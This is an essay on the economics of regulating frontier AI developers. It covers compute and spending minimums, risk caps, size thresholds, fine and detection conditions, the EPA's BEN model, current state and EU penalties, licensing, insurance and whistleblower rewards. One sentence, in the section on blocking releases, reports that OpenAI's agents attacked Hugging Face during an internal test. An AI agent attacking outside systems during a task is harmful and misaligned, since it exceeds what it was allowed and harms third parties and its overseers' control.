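If regulators require a test result, developers can find the cheapest way to pass, but they must all face the same test. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers' published capability thresholds differ substantially, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare them or check whether a model has crossed one. The paper warns of a race to the bottom if regulators set no common minimum.

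The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) that developers might have to use 25% of their compute for safety research. It would prefer to cap the existential risk from each company, perhaps at 1% per month, but acknowledges that risk assessments would be subjective and that developers would press assessors for low estimates.

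*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses that group's assumptions to compare the two. It models the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. Setting minimum shares of compute for customers and safety extends it to 30 months, whether or not the safety research works. If the research achieves nothing, these minimums raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer operates dangerous models for longer.

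With a risk limit, the delay depends on how productive safety research is. A limit that would delay development by 12 months at the assumed productivity would delay it by 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter of it. These numbers depend on forecasters' judgments rather than measurements, but they show that the regulator has to decide in advance whether to accept a later release or a higher risk if safety research is less productive than assumed.

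### A third of the research budget

The best-known proposal for a spending share is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in Science in May 2024), which calls for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. A third of the example developer's $8bn research budget would be about $2.67bn, or $2.1bn more than it now spends on safety.

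With the first harm curve described earlier, the best amount for society was $1,120m, or 14% of the research budget. Spending a third of the budget would be best if the harm were 5.7 times as large as that example assumed. This is quite possible if the harm includes catastrophes, so the proposal is not obviously too strict.

The larger problem is relabelling. Each $100m of capability research that the developer labels as safety saves it $100m of real safety work, and it can often do this without lying outright. For instance, the example developer could count mixed work as safety, raising its reported safety spending from $440m to $860m and saving $420m.

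To discourage developers from passing off capability research as safety work, the AI Futures Project would make them publish the code and results of any work that counts towards the minimum. A developer that disguised capability research would then be sharing it with its competitors. But developers might keep their best production code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, which would make the experiments less useful. The group therefore suggests starting the minimum at about 5% and raising it only if the work produces safety progress without much capability progress.

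A share also has the same weakness as a fixed dollar amount when safety gets cheaper. If the overhead of monitoring halves, the developer must spend the $150m it saves on other safety work, even if it has no worthwhile projects.

### How much society should spend

A regulator applying the marginal rule to extinction risk needs to put a value on reducing it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10m that US agencies use as the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per capita.

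In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction at the end of a period. If people spend x, the risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. Jones assumes that the risk is 1% in ten years' time, that half of it is removable, and that spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones also assumes that people care only about their own lives, not about future generations.

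Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows how this share changes when one assumption changes.

| Assumption (central value) | Lower value | Share of GDP | Higher value | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending (1%) | 0.5% | 8.3% | 2% | 23.2% |
| Part of the risk that spending can remove (50%) | 20% | 5.9% | 80% | 20.8% |
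| Part of the removable risk that a year's GDP removes (50%) | 20% | 7.2% | 80% | 12.5% |
| Value of a life ($10m) | $5m | 8.3% | $15m | 20.2% |
| Years until the risk arrives (10) | 5 | 16.9% | 20 | 10.2% |

Giving some weight to one future generation the size of today's population would raise the share to 29.5%. Jones also ran the selfish version ten million times with randomly chosen values. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and zero in 33.1%. These proportions reflect the ranges Jones chose, such as a risk of 0% to 2%, so they are not evidence of how likely each case is.

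The results depend most on the size of the risk and on how much of it spending can remove. In the central case, where spending could remove 50% of the risk, the first dollar is worth about three dollars by Jones's approximation. If spending could remove only 10%, the first dollar would be worth about 60 cents, and the best choice would be to spend nothing. Economists have studied the value of a life for decades, but nobody knows how much extinction risk a dollar of AI safety work removes.

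Using Jones's values, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion at $10m each, so spending $500m on the example standard is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about one in seven million. Nobody could measure such a small change, and a regulator who relied on this test could justify almost any standard. A more useful question is which of several standards would reduce the risk most for the same $500m.

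Jones assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. But if AI would save lives, for example by curing diseases, a standard that delays AI also delays those benefits. In earlier work, Jones found that people might accept fairly large risks for an AI that lowered mortality. The regulator should therefore count lost medical benefits, as well as the developer's lost profit, as a cost of delay.

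### Small developers and size thresholds

The example standard's tests, audits and reports cost $50m regardless of a developer's size. Because of fixed costs like these, regulators usually exempt small companies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply its proposed rules only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, by developers with more than $500m in AI revenue or more than $1bn in AI research spending. The research spending threshold matters because a company can build a very powerful model before it has many customers.

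A sharp threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. If a company earns 20 cents of profit on each dollar of revenue, it needs another $250m of sales to recover the $50m it must pay once its revenue passes $500m. A company that expects to reach $600m would therefore earn more by stopping at $499m or splitting in two. The regulator can detect this bunching by looking for an unusual number of companies just below the threshold and a gap just above it.

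A gradual threshold can prevent bunching. The government could pay the whole $50m for a company with $500m of revenue, and reduce its contribution steadily to zero at $1bn. Each extra dollar of revenue in that range would cost the company 10 cents in lost support but earn it 20 cents in profit, so it would still gain from growing. The regulator should also combine the revenue of companies with the same owner.

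Exempting small developers can leave large risks unregulated. Even a standard without exemptions can attract too many small firms. Spulber (1985) showed that a uniform pollution standard leads to too many firms and too much pollution in the long run, while a tax or tradable permits do not, because firms under a standard pay nothing for the pollution they are still allowed to emit. Similarly, an AI developer that meets a safety standard pays nothing for the risk that remains.

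Compute thresholds also go out of date. If algorithms keep improving at the rate CNAS estimated, a model that once needed 10²⁵ operations would need only a quarter as many after about 17 months, so the rule would no longer cover an equally dangerous new model. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would let more developers cross the threshold with models far behind the frontier. The regulator could avoid both errors by basing the threshold on tests of dangerous capabilities and using compute only to decide which models to test.

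### Standards beyond present technology

A regulator may want protection that no developer can provide yet. Suppose the best monitors catch 80% of planted harmful actions, and the regulator announces that monitors must catch 95% in three years. The example developer could spend $200m trying to develop such a monitor, with a 60% chance of success. If it fails to meet the standard, it will have to pay $150m a year for three years.

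Success would save the developer $450m, so the attempt is worth $270m on average, more than it costs. But if the developer thinks there is a 50% chance the regulator will postpone the deadline, the attempt is worth only $135m and the developer won't try. If every developer reasons this way, nobody will meet the standard and the regulator will probably have to postpone the deadline. A moderate charge can be more effective than a threat to ban the model, because developers are more likely to believe the regulator will collect it.

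A charge is not enough if missing the standard could lead to a catastrophe. In that case the regulator has to hold back the model until it meets the standard, which in effect imposes a pause of unknown length. In Gan's scenario, the most capable model is 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. Even if all compute went to safety research, meeting the limit would take at least 17 months at the assumed productivity.

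Gan also sets a deadline of 30 months, because a longer delay would let a foreign rival catch up. If safety research is only half as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both the risk limit and the deadline. If it is at least 69% as productive, a developer can meet both by doing only safety research for a year and then resuming development with the larger amount of compute it then has. At exactly 69%, the probability of catastrophe would be 8%, compared with 75% when developing at full speed, and customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

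A regulator should therefore ask for evidence of how quickly safety work is progressing before it promises both a risk limit and a date. If failure rates on the same safety tests have halved only once in the past year, a plan that needs nearly six halvings in 30 months is probably unrealistic.

### Revision dates

Weitzman had regulatory cycles of five to ten years in mind for carbon emissions. The failed forecasts and unstable cost functions described earlier suggest that AI costs change too quickly for cycles that long. More frequent revision also makes the choice between a charge and a requirement less important. The gap between them is proportional to the variance of marginal cost, so if yearly updates halved σ from 100 to 50, the $375m gap in the steep case would shrink to $94m.

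Planned revisions can also change which instrument is better. In *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, Pizer and Prest consider permits that firms can save for later or borrow from future years. Firms then base today's decisions on the rules they expect, and a government that updates the quantity well can get the best result in every period. This result probably doesn't apply to catastrophic AI risk, because extra safety this year cannot make up for a disaster next year.

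Anthropic suggests that policymakers could start with a lighter standard and adapt it as models become more capable and outside evaluation matures. Starting light limits the damage if costs turn out higher than expected. But while a regulator can later refund money or relax a rule, it cannot undo a catastrophe. It therefore makes sense to start with light standards for reporting and ordinary harms, where mistakes are easy to correct, and with strict standards for hazards that could be irreversible.

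The regulator can also decide in advance what would trigger a change, so that the standard costs little if the danger never appears. IFP, a US think tank, proposed in August 2026 that policymakers specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a developer crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move resources to safety research or to new uses of AI.

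For the example standard, the regulator could set the following schedule.

| When | What the regulator measures | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Every three months | Monitoring overhead at each developer | If it falls from 20% to 10%, monitoring covers twice as much internal use for the same $300m |
| After each major release | Weeks of delay that the tests caused | If tests delay a release by more than six weeks, the regulator looks for tests that developers can run earlier |
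| Every year | Test results, incidents and new capabilities | The required level of safety and the threshold for small developers |
| After two years | Total cost and evidence of harm prevented | The standard lapses unless the regulator renews it |

To avoid the ratchet effect, the regulator should base the first row on the average overhead at other developers. The standard in the last row could lapse because of a political dispute or a missed deadline, so for irreversible hazards it should stay in force until the regulator replaces it.

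## Setting penalties and inspections

A developer that ignores the example standard saves $500m a year. If inspectors rarely catch violations, or the law allows only small fines, a developer will make more money by ignoring the standard and paying the fine when it gets caught.

### The condition for compliance

The economist Gary Becker analysed crime as an ordinary choice under risk. In *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than that of the best alternative. For a developer that cares only about average profit, this becomes a simple condition. Let Y be the developer's profit before compliance costs, c the cost of complying, p the chance that the regulator catches and fines it, and F the fine. The developer earns Y − c if it complies and, on average, Y − pF if it doesn't. Complying is at least as profitable if

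p × F ≥ c

With a 25% chance of detection, the fine for the example developer must be at least $2bn, or 10% of its revenue. If the law caps fines at 3% of revenue, or $600m, the chance of detection must be at least 83%.

The $500m includes the $300m of profit the developer keeps by skipping the six-week delay. A regulator who counted only the $200m of avoided purchases would set the fine at $800m. The developer would then expect to pay $200m and save $500m.

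The fine must also grow with the length of the violation. If inspectors come once every three years, the developer has saved $1.5bn by the time they arrive, and with a 25% chance of detection the fine must be $6bn.

Other losses can make up part of the penalty. If losing customers after a scandal would cost the developer another $1bn in profit, a $1bn fine would be enough. This may be why some companies obey laws with small fines, but the threat of lost business helps less with safeguards that customers don't care about.

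Becker pointed out that a fine costs society almost nothing, because it only transfers money, while inspections take people's time. For offenders who care only about the expected fine, the cheapest policy is therefore a tiny chance of an enormous fine. A 1% chance of a $50bn fine deters the example developer as much as a 25% chance of a $2bn fine. But the developer may not have $50bn, and one mistaken finding could ruin an honest company.

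People with experience of the courts often believe that making punishment more likely deters offenders better than making it more severe. In Becker's model, this is true only of offenders who like risk. Nobody has measured whether AI developers like risk, but companies that bet billions of dollars on a single training run might. A 50% chance of a $1bn fine therefore seems a safer choice for the regulator than a 25% chance of a $2bn fine, if it can afford the extra inspections.

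### When the cost estimate is wrong

Suppose the regulator's $500m estimate of the saving could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

| True saving | Fine needed at 25% detection | Detection needed with a $600m cap |
|---|---|---|
| $250m | $1bn | 42% |
| $500m | $2bn | 83% |
| $1bn | $4bn | No rate is high enough |

If the regulator sets the fine at $2bn and the true saving is $1bn, the developer gains $500m on average by ignoring the standard. If the true saving is $250m, the developer complies and never pays the fine, so overestimating the saving does little harm. The regulator should therefore lean towards a high estimate of the saving when setting fines, provided that inspectors seldom accuse developers wrongly.

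If a fine is too low, regulators will see repeated violations by developers that have already paid it. A fine that is too high may lead developers to take wasteful precautions against accidental breaches or to leave the market.

### The BEN model

Since 1984, the EPA has used a computer model called BEN (short for "benefit") to calculate what polluters gain by breaking the rules. Under the agency's policy, set out in the Federal Register (2005), a civil penalty should at least recover this gain. The agency normally adds more for the seriousness of the violation, so that the violator ends up worse off than companies that complied.

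BEN compares the company's actual costs with what it would have spent by complying on time. The company only delays some costs, such as equipment it buys two years late, and gains what it earns on the money in the meantime. It avoids other costs entirely, such as the wages of people who would have run the equipment. BEN adjusts the on-time and actual costs for inflation and tax, converts them to their value on the day the violation began, and subtracts the actual costs from the on-time costs. It then adds interest up to the day the company pays the penalty.

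Suppose the example developer ignores the standard for one year, then complies, and pays its penalty a year after that. It has avoided $196m in costs: $150m for the half of the monitoring it would not otherwise have done, and $46m for tests, audits and routine reporting. It has also delayed spending $4m to set up its reporting system. We assume a 25% tax rate and a 10% interest rate, ignore inflation, and treat all the costs as due on the first day.

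| Step | Skipped safety work | Early release |
|---|---|---|
| Saving before tax | $196m avoided, $4m delayed by a year | $300m |
| Gain after tax | $147m | $225m |
| With two years' interest | $178m | $272m |

BEN would calculate only the middle column. It assumes that a company's revenue is the same whether or not it complies, so it leaves out the profit from an early release. The EPA calls this kind of gain an "illegal competitive advantage". After asking for public comments, the agency concluded that no general model could calculate such gains, and it calculates them case by case. For the example developer, BEN alone would miss 60% of the gain.

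To estimate the rest, an AI regulator needs sales figures from earlier launches and the release schedule the developer would have followed under the standard. It also needs to check whether the early release added profit or only made the same profit arrive sooner, which would be a far smaller gain.

BEN's inputs do not include the chance of detection. If the regulator recovered $450m from each violator it caught but caught only a quarter of them, the average penalty across all violators would be about $113m. Raising that average to $450m would require a fine of $1.8bn ($450m divided by 25%). This is close to the $2bn from the simple condition because the tax adjustment and two years' interest nearly cancel.

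One commenter suggested that the EPA should set the penalty at the violator's gain or the environmental damage, whichever is smaller. The economic argument is that a violation leaves society better off if it saves the violator more than the damage it causes. The EPA replied that the government should weigh harm against cost when it writes the rule, not when it penalizes a violation, and that the proposal would reward companies for breaking the law whenever the measurable damage was small. That reply is even stronger for AI, because a developer could skip its monitoring for a year and take a serious risk without causing any measurable damage.

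### Penalties now in law

Four laws set penalties for frontier developers. The example standard requires more than some of these laws do, so the table compares only the size of their penalties with the $500m saving.

| Law | What it punishes | Maximum for the example developer | Share of the $500m saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Breaking the rules for general-purpose models, withholding information or access, ignoring the Commission's measures | $600m | 120% |
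| California, SB 53 | Missing documents, prohibited statements, unreported incidents, breaking its own safety framework | $1m per violation | 0.2% |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same as California | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | 0.2%, then 0.6% |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Violations of the act, which also requires an independent audit | $1m, then $3m for later violations | 0.2%, then 0.6% |

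The European fines are the only ones large enough to matter for the whole standard. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps them at 3% of worldwide revenue in the preceding financial year or €15m, whichever is higher. They apply only to intentional or negligent violations. The Commission has been able to impose them since August 2026, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase them.

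The cap for a fast-growing developer could depend heavily on which year counts as the "preceding financial year". If it is the year before the violation, and the example developer's revenue has doubled since then, the cap is only $300m, and even certain detection would not deter the developer. If it is the year before the Commission's decision, growth raises the cap.

A percentage cap is also weak against small developers. A company with $500m of revenue could save $50m by skipping the tests, audits and reports, but could be fined at most €15m.

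California's maximum penalty, given in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, is tiny compared with the cost of monitoring or delay, but it is more reasonable for missing paperwork. The example developer would save about $6m by sending California nothing for a year. It would fail to file its framework, four quarterly summaries and one release report, and could owe up to $6m if each counted as a violation. The state would also easily notice that the documents were missing.

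If a developer promised full monitoring in its safety framework, at a cost of $300m a year, and then did only half of it, it would save $150m a year and risk a $1m penalty for each violation the state could prove. Punishing developers for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise little.

The gap is even wider for disasters. California's law defines a catastrophic risk partly by damage of more than $1bn, according to ETO AGORA's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The maximum penalty for one violation is $1m, a thousandth of that amount, although victims might also win compensation in court.

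New York originally set its maximum penalties at $10m and $30m, but lawmakers cut them to bring the law closer to California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Even $30m would have been only 6% of the example developer's saving. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* lists the current figures.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same maximum penalties for Illinois. The example developer's yearly audit costs $10m, so the developer would save money by paying one maximum penalty for each skipped audit, even if Illinois always caught the violation. Only the other consequences of breaking the law would give it a reason to comply.

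New York and Illinois can't fine anyone until January 2027, so only the EU and California could impose penalties before then. Starting that month, California must publish yearly summaries of safety incidents and of reports from employees, according to ZwillGen. A regulator could compare these summaries with the state's penalties to get a first idea of how often a reported problem leads to a fine.

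### Harm larger than the developer's assets

If a model causes a disaster, courts could make the developer pay for the damage, but only up to what it owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets who could cause a $100,000 accident. That person will take no more care than if the accident cost $30,000.

Suppose the example developer has assets of $50bn and could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The standard lowers the yearly chance of this from 2% to 1.9%. That prevents $1bn of expected harm for $500m, so society should want it. But even if the developer must pay for any catastrophe it causes, it can pay no more than its $50bn. Spending $500m to comply would therefore reduce its expected payment by only $50m, from $1bn to $950m.

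Shavell found that a negligence rule works better, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing. The developer would comply, since doing so avoids the whole $1bn in expected payments. If it had only $20bn in assets, its expected payment would be $400m, and it would ignore the standard. The rule also requires a court to decide what proper care was and whether the developer took it, which may be hard to prove after a catastrophe.

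Fines are also limited by what a developer owns. If the chance of detection is 25%, a small developer that saves $50m by skipping tests, audits and reports should face a $200m fine. If it owns only $100m, the regulator has to raise the chance of detection to 50% for a fine it can pay to deter it. EPA's *Penalty and Financial Models* describes a separate model, ABEL, that uses three to five years of tax returns to evaluate whether a company can afford a penalty. An AI regulator could run a similar check before any violation to find the developers that fines won't deter.

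A developer could also put its most dangerous models in a subsidiary with few assets. One remedy Shavell discusses is to make parent companies or shareholders liable too. This helps if they have money to lose and enough control to make the subsidiary safer.

### Low detection and the gain from being first

The required fine rises steeply as the chance of detection falls. At a 5% chance, the example developer's fine would be $10bn, or half of its revenue. Regulators also have trouble estimating this chance, because they don't know how many violations they missed.

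One way to estimate the share of violations that inspectors find is to send two teams to inspect the same developers separately. Suppose the first team finds 20 violations, the second finds 15, and five appear on both lists. The first team found a third of the violations on the second team's list, so it probably finds about a third of all violations. This estimate will be too high if both teams miss the same well-hidden violations. Planting a few known violations, with a developer's consent, would expose that error.

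More inspections help. If each has a 25% chance of catching the example developer, seven in a year would have an 87% chance of catching it, enough for a $600m fine to deter it. This assumes that the inspections are independent, but a developer that can hide its violation from one team can probably hide it from the next team that asks the same questions.

Even good detection may not deter a developer that wants to release its model first. Suppose the example developer releases early and gains customers who stay for three years and add 5% to its revenue. After the cost of serving them, they are worth $800m a year, or $2.4bn in all. With a 25% chance of detection, the fine would have to be $9.6bn to offset this gain, and a fine of $600m would not deter the developer even if the regulator always caught it. The regulator may not learn how long the customers stay until years after the release.

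### Blocking a release

A regulator that can block a release does not have to estimate that gain in advance. Anthropic has proposed giving the US government this power, along with fines that are tied to worldwide revenue and rise with each repeat violation.

Blocking a model's release works well for duties that the developer must complete beforehand, because developers can't sell a model to the public in secret. If each week of delay costs the example developer $50m, a ten-week block costs it $500m, as much as it could save by ignoring the standard.

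Blocking a release also deprives customers of a better model, whereas a fine only transfers money. The regulator therefore needs to know what each week of delay costs customers as well as the developer. It also needs to know how often its tests wrongly fail safe models. If they fail 10% of safe models and each failure delays release by ten weeks, the average delay for a safe model is one week, which costs the developer $50m.

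Blocking a model's release does not address the risks from models that a developer uses only internally. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before OpenAI had decided whether to release them.

### Licensing

A licence could cover internal use if developers needed one to train or run powerful models at all. A developer that broke the rules would risk losing its future profits. For a developer that expects to earn $3bn next year, a one-year suspension would be a larger penalty than the $2bn fine.

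However, developers have to believe the threat. A government might hesitate to suspend a developer whose models thousands of businesses rely on, so short suspensions of particular activities may deter better than a threat to close the company. New York's new oversight office will register developers and charge them fees, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, but registration gives the state much less power over developers than a licence it can refuse.

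The regulator could make a minimum level of assets a condition of the licence, so that developers can pay for more of the harm they cause. Shavell warns that this shuts out some firms that ought to operate. Suppose a small developer has a 0.2% chance each year of causing $10bn of harm. Its expected harm is $20m a year, so it should operate if its work is worth more than that to society after other costs. A rule requiring it to own $10bn would exclude it even then. To set the minimum, the regulator needs to know the expected harm, the cost of raising capital, and the cost to a small firm of applying for a licence.

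### Embedded inspectors

Inspectors who work inside a developer can make fines effective by raising the chance of detection. Suppose 20 inspectors cost $10m a year and raise that chance from 25% to 85%. With the $600m cap, the expected fine rises from $150m to $510m, just above the example developer's saving. With a $1m cap, the same inspectors would raise the expected fine by only $600,000, though they could still warn the regulator of danger.

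The regulator needs to know how much each extra inspector raises the chance of detecting problems, and how much staff time the developer spends answering inspectors' questions. It also has to watch for inspectors who become too friendly with the people they inspect. If inspectors embedded at the developer report fewer problems each year but surprise visits by outsiders find as many as before, the regulator should rotate the embedded inspectors.

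### Compulsory insurance

Developers with few assets have little reason to buy liability insurance. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 would spend 70% of the premium covering harm they would never have to pay for. A government can require insurance, but whether this improves safety depends on what the insurer can observe.

Suppose a developer has $200m in assets and could cause $10bn of harm, and a safety measure would cut the yearly chance of that harm by 0.1 percentage points.

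| Insurance | What the measure saves the developer |
|---|---|
| None | $0.2m |
| Full cover, insurer sees the measure and lowers the premium | $10m |
| Full cover, insurer can't see the measure | Nothing |

If an insurer can't check a developer's work, a fully insured developer has less reason to be careful than it would without insurance. Compulsory insurance therefore needs inspections too.

An advantage of insurance is that neither the regulator nor the insurer needs to know what a safety measure costs, because the developer compares that cost with the cut in its premium and decides whether to adopt the measure. But the insurer needs to know how likely the harm is and how much each measure reduces it. For rare catastrophes, insurers have no claims records, and the harm could exceed their assets.

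### Whistleblower rewards

Employees often know about a violation long before an inspector does. California's law protects those who report serious risks, but those who sue can win only an injunction and their attorneys' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). Illinois requires stronger internal reporting channels, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

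A reward could compensate employees for what they risk by reporting their employer. Suppose an engineer would lose $5m in pay and shares by doing so, and has a 50% chance of being proved right. She needs a reward of at least $10m to break even. If the reward were a tenth of the fine, she would receive $200m from a $2bn fine but only $100,000 from a $1m fine. If fines are small, the government would have to pay for the reward from other funds.

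To set the reward, the regulator needs to know what employees stand to lose by reporting, which it can estimate from pay and share records. It needs to know the cost of compliance only to set the fine. Very large rewards could encourage false reports, or lead employees to wait while the violation and the fine grow. The regulator can discourage waiting by reducing the reward for each month that an employee knew about a violation without reporting it.
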